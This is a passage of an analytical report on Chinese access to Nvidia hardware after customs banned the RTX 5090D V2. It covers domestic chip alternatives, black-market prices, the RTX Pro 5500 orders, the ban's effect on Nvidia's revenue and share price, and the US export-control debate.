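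Some Chinese developers say they have trained models on Chinese hardware. Huawei said in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The speech-technology company iFlytek says it trained its Spark models on Ascends, and Zhipu says the same of GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026. So it is possible to train a large model on Ascends. But Huawei can call on the people who designed the chip, and none of these models is among the Chinese models that outside developers use most.

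There seems to be no firm public evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, has trained a flagship model entirely on Chinese chips. They may have done so without announcing it. But officials who want to promote Chinese chips probably would not have let companies buy H200s for training in July 2026 if Chinese chips were already good enough for it.

### Gaming cards

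Gamers have much less choice. Asia Times names Lisuan Technology and Moore Threads among the Chinese companies that could gain from the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. It reports that Lisuan's new card, the LX 7G100, is "said to be equivalent" to Nvidia's RTX 4080. But it also says the RTX 5080, which remained on sale, is several times faster than any Chinese card. These claims conflict, because the RTX 5080 is only modestly faster than the RTX 4080 in most games.

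The comparison with the RTX 4080 is almost certainly the mistake. When Lisuan presented the design in 2025, it compared the card with the much cheaper RTX 4060 and rated its own card at up to 24 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 4080 performs about 49 trillion and the RTX 5080 about 56 trillion. No known independent test puts the LX 7G100 close to either card.

Moore Threads has sold a gaming card, the MTT S80, since 2022. It has 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as the RTX 5080, and a rated speed of about 14 trillion operations per second. Reviewers found that it performed far below even that rating and that many games ran badly or not at all, although later software helped. In December 2025 the company announced a new gaming chip, Lushan, and claimed fifteen times the S80's performance in major games. No independent review appears to have confirmed this.

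Software is again a large part of the problem. Developers test their games on Nvidia and AMD cards, so a newcomer has to find and fix faults in thousands of existing titles. Beijing can order state-funded data centres to buy Ascends, but it has no similar way to make players accept a card that cannot run their favourite games. The LX 7G100 is not much use to home AI developers either, because its 12 gigabytes of memory could not hold the 32-billion-parameter model that fits on the banned card.

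## Nvidia chips in China after the ban

Chinese users could still get Nvidia hardware after the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. Between May and early December 2026, they could buy old stock, weaker products that neither government had banned, and smuggled hardware at very high prices. Some rented computers abroad, and a few large companies received H200s. By October, Chinese companies had also ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, but there is no sign that any had arrived by early December.

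### Old stock and legal alternatives

Nobody appears to have published reliable figures for the V2's stock or retail price in China after 15 May. Colorful said it was still making and selling the card in early June, which suggests that supplies did not run out immediately. How long they lasted depended on how many cards shops held and whether factories could still get the chips, neither of which is known.

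The best available price comparison is from September 2025, when the standard RTX 5090 sold on the grey market for under 25,000 yuan (about $3,500), according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. If the price was still that low after the ban, it limited what sellers could charge for the V2, since few people would pay more for the reduced card than for the full one.

At least one state laboratory was buying Nvidia hardware a month after the ban. On 17 June, China's government procurement website announced the winner of a contract to supply "RTX5090" and DGX Spark products to the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The contract was worth only 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), enough for at most nine V2s at the official price.

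The announcement does not identify the version of the RTX 5090. The standard card needs a US licence for export to China, while the V2 does not. Radio Free Asia concludes that the Jinan centre could not legally buy either, because it is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The contract suggests that Beijing had not told every public laboratory to avoid Nvidia. It does not show that customs was still letting the cards in, because the supplier may have had them in stock before 15 May.

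The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI, and Nvidia's Chinese website lists places to buy it. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, but its memory bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of the V2's. It can hold the 70-billion-parameter model that would need two V2s, but would generate at most about 8 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The RTX 5080 is much faster but has only 16 gigabytes of memory. A developer who wanted both speed and enough memory for a medium-sized model had no close legal replacement for the V2 at a similar price.

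### Prices on the black market

In June several news sites reported that banned Blackwell hardware was selling in China for twice its earlier price. The original report was in the Financial Times, which had interviewed several Chinese chip traders, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese summary. The traders said that the price of the DGX B300, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan (about $570,000).

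The doubling was therefore relative to the earlier Chinese black-market price. The gap with the American price was wider. The Chinese outlet Mydrivers, in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), reported that the server cost more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in China and about $400,000 in the United States.

A Wccftech headline, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026), says that RTX cards doubled in price as well, but it may refer to workstation cards. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), a Korean article on Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips, reports that the price of the RTX Pro 6000D in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it. Neither source is good evidence that the V2 doubled in price.

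The ban on the gaming card explains little of the rise in server prices. Mydrivers reports that the DGX B300 already cost close to $1 million in April, so most of the increase came before customs listed the V2. The outlet attributes the increase mainly to a US crackdown on indirect shipments. Nvidia had also warned that it would not service or support B300 systems diverted to restricted countries.

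By late November, sellers in China were openly asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). That implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000, well above the June figure. The US price may also have risen, or the two articles may be comparing different configurations. Even so, US controls had not stopped the trade but had made it extremely expensive, with the Chinese price rising from under three times the US price to at least five times in five months.

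### Smuggling and rented computers

The total number of smuggled chips is unknown, but the Financial Times earlier reported that at least $1 billion worth were smuggled in three months of 2025. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Smuggling on the 2025 scale would add substantially to that, though the same money would buy fewer chips at that autumn's prices.

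In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). After pressure from Washington, Nvidia had introduced tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, the places that had come up most often in recent chip-diversion cases. US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro in March.

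The cut was in the number of customers, not chips, so if most of the excluded companies were small, Nvidia's sales in the region may have fallen by much less than half. Exclusion does not prove that a company had sent chips to China, and Constantin notes that companies can apply again after making changes.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. US officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

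The case drew new attention in November 2026 because a former Megaspeed executive was at the centre of the scandal that led to Huang's resignation. Radio Free Asia reports suspicions that she also helped Chinese clients obtain restricted chips, but no public court finding supports this.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally until the November export rule, so how much of Megaspeed's business broke US rules depends partly on where the chips were. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, which is the best indication of the size of the overseas rental market. Cloud contracts often run for several years, so the annual value would be lower, but it could still be as large as the known smuggling trade.

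### The RTX Pro 5500

The RTX Pro 5500 has the same processor design as the RTX 5090 and the banned V2, but it has 84 gigabytes of memory, three and a half times as much as the V2. The reported US limit applies to memory bandwidth, not capacity, so Nvidia could add memory as long as the card's bandwidth stayed within the limit.

The two cards must otherwise be very similar. If the RTX Pro 5500 needs no US licence, it has to stay under the same limit on total processing performance (TPP) as the V2 and, if the trade press is right, the same limit on memory bandwidth. The V2 is already close to both limits, so the new card can be at most about 1% faster in AI calculations, by the US measure, and 4% faster at reading its memory. The V2 is weaker almost entirely because it has less memory.

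The extra memory lets a single RTX Pro 5500 run larger AI models than a single V2 can. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes. It would fit on one RTX Pro 5500, with 24 gigabytes left for working data, but would need at least three V2s. One RTX Pro 5500 could generate at most about 23 tokens a second with this model, which is slow for one user but acceptable if the card serves many users at once. According to 권, Chinese companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference.

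권 also writes that the RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese companies were reluctant to buy in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. The 6000D cost about $7,000, while the 5500 costs about $11,400, over 60% more. The same companies, much more desperate for computing power a year later, ordered the 5500 in huge numbers.

When China's industry ministry (MIIT) signalled in late September that it might approve purchases of the card, shares in Chinese chip companies fell, presumably because investors expected Nvidia to take sales from them.

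### Six million orders

On 20 October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg put Chinese orders at $70 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* describes this as a rise from $35 billion, but the two figures cover different groups of buyers. Reuters had already reported that total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million cards.

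| Report | Buyers | Cards | Price each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, October | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 3 million | About $11,400 | Over $35 billion |
| Reuters, October | All Chinese customers | Over 6 million | About $11,400 | Over $68 billion (calculated) |
| Bloomberg, November | Those three and others | About 6.4 million (calculated) | $11,000 | $70 billion |

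Total orders may therefore have hardly changed between the two reports.

Prices explain much of the rush. The table below compares what a Chinese buyer would pay for each unit of computing power and of memory bandwidth. It uses the official price of the V2 and the reported price of the RTX Pro 5500. For the H200 and B300, it uses an eighth of the asking price of an eight-chip server. The RTX Pro 5500 figures assume the card is right at the US limits.

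| Product | Price per chip or card | Memory | Price per unit of TPP | Price per GB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D V2 | $2,299 | 24GB | $0.48 | $1.70 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | $11,400 | 84GB | $2.40 | $8.10 |
| H200, October | About $112,500 | 141GB | $7.10 | $23 |
| B300, late November | Up to $425,000 | 288GB | $7.10 | $53 |

On both measures, the RTX Pro 5500 costs about a third as much as an H200 on China's unofficial market. This somewhat overstates the workstation card's price advantage, because the server prices include the rest of the machine and the fast links that make the H200 and B300 suitable for large training runs. Those links matter much less for inference with a model that fits on one card. The V2 cost even less at its official price, so small developers lost a cheaper option if they could no longer find one at that price.

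Nvidia cannot make nearly enough of the new cards. One of Reuters' sources said the company had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Bloomberg's sources expected Chinese companies to receive "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" over the next few months, a period that Radar Digital's *Nvidia* gives as about four months, ending in early 2027. Bloomberg's two figures are consistent, since 1% of 6.4 million is 64,000.

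At that rate Chinese buyers would get about 190,000 cards a year, or 3% of their orders. To reach the 5% to 10% that Reuters reported (300,000 to 600,000 cards), Nvidia would have to increase deliveries later in 2027 or take longer than a year.

An earlier report had mentioned 500,000 cards a quarter. That would be plausible for worldwide production, since it comes to 2 million a year and the maximum is 3 million, but it was about ten times too high as a forecast of early deliveries to China.

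권 writes that Nvidia will probably use much of TSMC's capacity for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre products. Nvidia probably earns more from Rubin than from workstation cards, which would give it little reason to make fewer Rubin chips and more cards. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the company again blamed "outdated" export controls. The controls help explain why Chinese companies want this card instead of a better one, but not why Nvidia cannot make more of it.

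The 6 million figure probably overstates real demand, because a company that needs 10,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for 100,000. The order total is better evidence of a severe shortage than of how many cards Chinese companies could install and pay for.

### Export permission and first deliveries

The US appears to allow exports of the RTX Pro 5500 to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Reuters calls the chip "export-compliant", and Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes it as fully compliant with US restrictions. Neither cites a ruling by US officials, and none seems to be public. This is unsurprising because exporters normally classify their own products and do not need approval for each model below the limits.

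The permission has exceptions. For example, the Jinan centre could not legally buy the card while still on the Entity List. Washington could also change the rules, as it did for the A800 and the H20, and US officials would find a card with $70 billion in orders hard to overlook.

Nvidia planned to supply the first samples in December and start commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, according to 권. No delivery to a Chinese customer was publicly known by early December. However, Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 cards. At $11,400 each, they would cost $228 million. Tansun warned investors that supply shortages and foreign technology restrictions might delay or reduce the delivery.

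Chinese customs could still stop the cards, as it stopped the H200 in January. MIIT's signal in September was encouraging for buyers, but it was not an import permit, and Beijing has not published a decision on the card.

### Why Beijing might admit a card with more memory

Officials have not explained why they would allow the RTX Pro 5500 and keep out the V2. The best-supported reason for a change of policy is a shortage of Chinese chips. When MIIT asked about the Nvidia card, Huawei's Ascend 910C had already sold out and Chinese chipmakers were raising their prices. Beijing had wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, the market where Chinese suppliers were strongest. Companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so allowing it suggests that Chinese suppliers could not meet that demand, even with newer products such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

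The card could still hurt Chinese chipmakers if Nvidia made enough of it. By TPP, one RTX Pro 5500 equals at most about 0.3 of an H100. All 6.4 million cards would equal about 1.9 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The 64,000 cards expected by early 2027 would equal only about 19,000 H100s, or 2% of that estimate. With so few cards, Beijing can relieve a few companies' shortages with almost no risk to Huawei. But it is unclear whether officials knew in September how few cards Nvidia could deliver.

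Another possible reason is that the RTX Pro 5500 avoids the US conditions on the H200, such as the customer checks and the tariff. This would explain a preference for it over the H200, but not the different treatment of the V2, which also needed no licence.

Control over buyers explains that difference better, since officials can track workstation cards more easily than gaming cards sold in shops. But the evidence is mixed. About half of the orders came from companies other than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, including much smaller ones such as Tansun and the software company Weimob. If Beijing wanted to limit the card to a few trusted companies, it had not yet discouraged others from ordering.

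If Beijing meant the signal as a concession to Washington, Nvidia's limited production made it a small one.

The shortage could explain why Beijing became more willing to accept Nvidia chips between May and September, but on its own it would also have been a reason to let the V2 back in, since the V2 was cheaper for the same computing power and companies could have used it for smaller models. If Beijing also wanted to know who was buying the chips and how many, it makes more sense that officials considered the workstation card and apparently left the gaming card on the banned list.

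## The effect on Nvidia's revenue and earnings

The ban on the RTX 5090D V2 probably cost Nvidia less than 1% of its revenue. Readers of the press coverage could easily overestimate the loss, because reports mentioned the card together with much larger figures for Nvidia's sales of licensed data-centre chips to China and for the sales it might make if both governments opened the market. Farhath, for example, listed a $14 billion estimate for the H200 among the three main points of an article about the gaming card.

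### China's share before the ban

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2027 began in late January 2026. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for about a fifth of the company's revenue in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces data from Nvidia's annual report. Their spending fell from $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025, or 19% of the total, to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, or 9%. Their share fell mainly because sales to other customers grew so fast that Nvidia's total revenue rose by $85 billion.

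Nvidia originally reported about $17 billion in revenue from China for fiscal 2025, counting sales by billing address. In fiscal 2026 it began counting them by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated the earlier years. Neither method shows how many chips end up in China. Nvidia considers only the company that buys from it directly, so a sale to a Chinese card maker such as Colorful counts as Chinese even when Colorful sells the cards in Europe. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips to build servers for Alibaba, Nvidia counts the sale as Taiwanese.

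### The H20 charge

In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China. The US government then required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and for supplies it had already promised to buy.

A company normally records the cost of a product when it sells it. If it concludes that it cannot sell the product, it has to record the cost immediately, with no revenue to offset it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell to 60.5% that quarter. Without the charge, it would have been about 71%. The H20 was hard to sell outside China because customers elsewhere could buy better chips. Nvidia reversed only $180 million of the charge in the following quarter, according to a note in its August results (Nvidia, 2026).

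The licences that Washington granted that summer brought Nvidia very little revenue. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)). Nvidia had therefore lost most of its licensed data-centre business in China well before customs acted against the gaming card.

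### Results from May to November 2026

Nvidia has published three sets of results since the ban. The table uses Nvidia's two business lines, Data Center and Edge Computing, which includes gaming.

| Quarter ended | Results published | Total revenue | Data Center | Edge Computing | Hopper data-centre sales to China | Forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | 20 May | $81.6bn | $75.2bn | $6.4bn | None | $91bn |
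| 26 July 2026 | 26 August | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | $7.2bn | Under $0.9bn | $108bn |
| 25 October 2026 | 17 November | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | $8.2bn | $2.4bn | $130bn |

Nvidia released its May results a day after the Financial Times reported the ban. The quarter had ended 19 days before customs listed the card, so any effect could appear only in the forecast. Nvidia forecast revenue of $91 billion, plus or minus 2%, and said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China", according to the full release carried by MFN, a Swedish news distributor.

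This exclusion covers AI processors and the systems built around them, but not the networking equipment that connects them, or gaming and workstation cards. Nvidia did not mention the RTX 5090D V2 in the release, so it is unclear whether the company had lowered its gaming forecast.

Nvidia used the same wording in August and November. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, summarises the November forecast as "excluding China", which is too broad. The forecast could still include sales in China of gaming cards and any RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards that Nvidia manages to deliver.

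In the quarter to July, revenue was $5.2 billion above Nvidia's forecast and $4 billion above analysts' estimates, which Fortune (2026) put at $92.2 billion. Nvidia had started to deliver H200s, but all its Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or less than $890 million. The quarterly filing of 26 August (Nvidia, 2026) also reports a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of the year for surplus H200s and purchase commitments.

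Nvidia does not report gaming sales by country, so its August results did not show what the ban cost, although The Next Web had expected them to. Its revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong rose from $4.6 billion in the quarter before the ban to $7.9 billion. H200 sales can account for less than $0.9 billion of that $3.3 billion increase, which Nvidia did not explain. The rest may have come from Chinese companies equipping data centres abroad or from Chinese manufacturers with customers in other countries.

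In November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier and $7.8 billion above its August forecast. The forecast had included no data-centre computing revenue from China, so the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales there accounted for almost a third of the excess over the forecast.

Nvidia then forecast $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, plus or minus 3%. This looks like growth of 12%, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) notes in passing. Average weekly revenue gives a fairer comparison:

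Quarter to October: $115.8 billion ÷ 13 = $8.9 billion a week

Quarter to January: $130 billion ÷ 14 = $9.3 billion a week

That is an increase of about 4%. Without the Hopper sales to China, which Nvidia has stopped, the October quarter would have averaged $8.7 billion a week, and the increase would be about 6%. Losing these sales therefore takes roughly two percentage points off one quarter's growth. Nvidia did not seem worried about the longer run, since on the same call it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

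The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could still reduce Nvidia's earnings. If Nvidia owns most of those 600,000 chips and each cost about $5,000 to make, its stock there cost about $3 billion, plus any US import duty already paid. The $5,000 is a rough estimate based on a $20,000 selling price and Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75%. A $3 billion charge would be smaller than the H20 charge and less than 5% of the October quarter's net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia could also avoid much of it by selling the chips in other countries, which was much harder with the H20.

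Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter. The decline amounts to about $4 billion, enough to include a charge of this size, but Nvidia has not linked the decline to such a charge. The new Vera Rubin systems and more expensive memory alone may explain it.

### How much the banned card brought in

Nvidia has never published sales of the RTX 5090D V2. It also stopped reporting gaming separately at the start of fiscal 2027, when it merged several business lines into Edge Computing, as Our World in Data (2026) explains in notes to its chart of Nvidia's revenue. Edge Computing includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. It sets a ceiling for the card's sales in the last full quarter before the ban:

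$6.369 billion ÷ $81.615 billion = 7.8% of revenue

This ceiling may be slightly too low. Nvidia also divides its revenue into two accounting segments, one of which, Graphics, contains all GeForce gaming cards and RTX workstation cards. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the April quarter gives Graphics revenue of $7.065 billion, more than all of Edge Computing, so some graphics products must count as Data Center sales in the other breakdown. Using the Graphics figure raises the ceiling to 8.7%.

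Nvidia's gaming revenue puts a lower ceiling on the V2's share of total revenue. Gaming brought in $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025, when Nvidia still reported it separately. If gaming revenue was about the same in the April 2026 quarter, it made up 5.3% of the total. The V2's share would have been smaller, because that figure includes all of Nvidia's gaming products worldwide and the V2 was a single expensive model sold in one country.

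The Next Web says the card brought in "a low-single-digit percentage" of quarterly revenue. It cites "published unit-economics" without giving a source or the number of cards sold. In the April quarter, 1% of revenue was $816 million, equal to 19% of the earlier gaming total, and 3% was $2.4 billion, equal to 57%. A single card for China is unlikely to have brought in more than half of Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue.

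Another check is how many cards Nvidia would have needed to sell. The V2's official price was $2,299, but card makers and shops keep part of that. The table assumes that Nvidia received $1,500 per card, which is a guess and probably too high.

| Cards sold per quarter | Nvidia's revenue | Share of April-quarter revenue | Share of $4.3bn in gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $75m | 0.1% | 2% |
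| 100,000 | $150m | 0.2% | 3% |
| 300,000 | $450m | 0.6% | 10% |
| 544,000 | $816m | 1.0% | 19% |
| 1,630,000 | $2.4bn | 3.0% | 57% |

Chinese customers would have had to buy over half a million of these cards every quarter for The Next Web's claim to be true even at 1%. If Nvidia received the full retail price, they would still have had to buy about 355,000 a quarter.

The July results make a high figure even less likely. Customs listed the card 18 days into that 91-day quarter. If the V2 had been earning $816 million a quarter and its sales stopped on 15 May, it would have brought in only about $160 million in the July quarter. Total Edge Computing revenue rose from $6.4 billion to $7.2 billion, so the rest of the segment would have had to grow by 27% in three months. If the card had been earning 3% of Nvidia's revenue, the rest of the segment would have had to grow by 71%. The whole segment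 had grown by 10% in the previous quarter.

This test depends on sales having stopped, but Colorful said in June that it was still making and selling the card. Nvidia also reported strong demand for workstations, so the rest of the segment could have grown quickly. It said that consumer PC sales were slower because memory and complete systems had become expensive, but it had given the same explanation for the quarter before the ban. The results show no sign of a large loss from the V2.

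The ban therefore probably reduces Nvidia's revenue by well under 1%, or no more than a few hundred million dollars a quarter. If Nvidia lost $150 million of sales at a 75% gross margin, its net income would fall by about $94 million after tax. Across 24.3 billion shares, that is 0.4 cents per share, compared with earnings of $2.46 per share in the July quarter. The actual loss may be smaller, because Nvidia can use the same processor design in other cards and some Chinese customers presumably bought an RTX 5080 instead.

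### Licensed chips and an open market

The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales is a firmer number, since it comes from Nvidia. It was 2.1% of revenue in the October quarter:

$2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion = 2.1%

Farhath does not say what period KeyBanc's estimate of over $14 billion for the H200 covers. If it covers a year, the chip would bring in $3.5 billion a quarter, or 3.8% of the $91 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia was forecasting at the time. The higher estimate attributed to KeyBanc's John Vinh, $30 billion for 1.5 million chips, would be 8.2% of that forecast if spread over a year.

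In the October quarter, Nvidia sold licensed chips at about two-thirds of the rate implied by KeyBanc's $14 billion estimate, even though Beijing was still restricting imports. The estimate looks reasonable, or even cautious, for a market without those restrictions. But $14 billion is small compared with Nvidia's growth elsewhere. MarketBeat (2026) reported from the May call that Nvidia's revenue had just risen by $13.5 billion in a single quarter.

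An open market would be worth much more, because Nvidia could also sell its newer chips. In November 2025, Huang estimated the opportunity at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. That is twice what all customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong spent in fiscal 2025. Huang was lobbying for permission to sell there, so he had a reason to estimate high. The estimate also depends on both governments approving the sales and on Nvidia having enough chips.

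| | Revenue per quarter | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D V2 | Probably well under $0.8bn | Under 1% of the April quarter |
| Licensed Hopper sales, October quarter | $2.4bn | 2.1% of that quarter |
| H200 without Chinese restrictions, KeyBanc | $3.5bn | 3.8% of the $91bn forecast |
| Open Chinese market, Huang | $12.5bn | 10.8% of the October quarter |

Only the Hopper figure is a measured amount. KeyBanc's and Huang's figures are for sales that never took place, so Nvidia cannot have lost those sales through the ban on a gaming card.

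### The share price

On 20 May, before the results, Nvidia's shares were up by more than 18% for the year, Farhath reported. They had ended 2025 at about $186.50, so they were trading at around $220, some 3% below the record set on 13 May. Users of the investor site Stocktwits had become more optimistic about the company over the previous 24 hours, despite the news of the ban. (Small investors on one website are weak evidence of what the market as a whole thought.)

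It is impossible to tell how the ban alone affected Nvidia's share price. The Financial Times published its article on 19 May, and Nvidia released its results shortly after the US market closed on 20 May. Investors had little more than one trading day in between to react to the ban, and they were also preparing for the results and wondering what Huang would say about his trip to Beijing.

Nvidia then reported revenue $2.4 billion above the average estimate quoted by Farhath, and its new forecast was about $4 billion above analysts' expectations. It also announced another $80 billion of share buybacks and raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents. A change in the share price after that evening would reflect all of this good news, as well as general market movements.

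The ban's direct effect on Nvidia's share price would have been too small to notice. If investors valued Nvidia in proportion to its revenue, a loss of 0.2% of sales would take about 44 cents off a $220 share, and the price often moves by several dollars in a day. The ban could have had a larger effect if investors took it as a sign that Beijing would also keep out the H200. Investors may have reacted this way in September 2025, when the shares fell on reports that Beijing had told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D.

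The share price reactions to later results are also hard to attribute to China. In August the shares first slipped, then rose more than 5% in after-hours trading as executives spoke to analysts, according to Fortune. Nvidia had just forecast 70% growth for fiscal 2028, while analysts expected 44%. In November, investors had to weigh the end of the H200 shipments at the same time as Huang's resignation and his offer to return, which the board rejected.

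### Lost developers and stronger rivals

Nvidia's executives worry more about how losing China affects the company's competitiveness. Kress said in November 2025 that Nvidia needs access to China to remain competitive, Fortune (2025) reported. Orders that go to Huawei instead help fund Huawei's next chip, and Huawei needs that money far more than Nvidia does. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the July quarter.

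Software is the more serious problem, because customers stay with Nvidia when their programs are written for CUDA. Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used open models, which anyone can download. If their engineers design and test these models mainly on Huawei's chips, the models may eventually run best on those chips, giving users in other countries a reason to consider buying them. Nvidia warned investors in its August filing that demand for its products could fall if open models run mainly on competitors' hardware.

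For now, Nvidia is working to prevent this. In the July quarter it optimised several open models for its RTX products, including DeepSeek v4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, but that helps only people who can buy the cards. The V2 matters more for bringing developers to CUDA than for Nvidia's financial results, because students and small companies often learn CUDA on a gaming card. Developers in China can still learn it on an RTX 5080, though only with smaller models, so the ban weakens Nvidia's position but doesn't eliminate it.

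### Whether lost Chinese sales are cheap

Nvidia has had more demand than it can meet, so the immediate cost of losing Chinese customers is much lower. If another customer is waiting for the same chip at the same price, Nvidia loses no revenue when a Chinese company cannot buy it. "Cloud GPUs are sold out," Huang said in Nvidia's November 2025 results, and the company still reported supply constraints in August 2026.

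Nvidia may earn more by selling the H200 outside China. Chips for China are subject to the 25% US import tariff, and Nvidia said in August that it had been unable to pass any of this on to its customers. For example, an H200 that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 would earn a gross profit of $15,000 if sold to an American data centre, but only $10,000 if sold to a Chinese company and customs charges the tariff on the full price.

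A similar argument applies to the V2. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, uses the same processor design and costs about five times as much, and Nvidia can make far fewer of them than customers have ordered. If Nvidia is short of processors, it should prefer to put them in workstation cards. The advantage is smaller if memory is the limit, because each RTX Pro 5500 needs three and a half times as much memory as a V2.

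Nvidia took the $0.4 billion H200 charge because it had more H200s than it expected to sell, even though it could not make enough of its newer products. Customers waiting for Blackwell or Rubin systems will not necessarily accept an older chip instead, and the H20 was even harder to sell.

Supply may also catch up with demand. In the July quarter, Nvidia raised its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion. If customers outside China later want fewer chips than Nvidia planned for, Chinese orders would become much more valuable, but by then more Chinese companies may have moved their software to Huawei.

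## The debate over US export controls and AI advantage

The risk of losing Chinese developers to Huawei is also Nvidia's main political argument for selling chips to China. Opponents reply that AI depends on computing power, so the United States should not sell that power to a rival. The disagreement is partly about what the United States should lead in, since Huang wants American chips and software to be the world's standard, while his critics care more about which country has the most capable AI models.

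### The case for selling

Huang gave his fullest defence of sales in April 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where the host, Dwarkesh Patel, challenged him on nearly every step. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese companies publish more open models than anyone else.
2. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and CUDA software tend to stay with them, because switching takes a lot of time and money.
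3. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, these developers will build for Chinese chips, and their open models will eventually run best on those chips.
4. Companies in India, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia will adopt the models and buy the chips that suit them.
5. The United States should therefore compete in China, while American customers get the newest chips first and the largest share of them.

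Supporters add that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Huang repeated the main principles in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), but said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, after Trump assured it that Huang was not a security risk.

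Huang's allies in the administration have accepted only part of this argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but his department still barred Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

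Patel mainly objected to the claim that developers stay with Nvidia. He said Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built successful rivals. American AI companies also run their models on several makes of chip. Huang replied that drivers can change car brands overnight but programmers cannot easily change computing platforms. Both have a point, because a small lab pays far more per chip to switch than ByteDance does.

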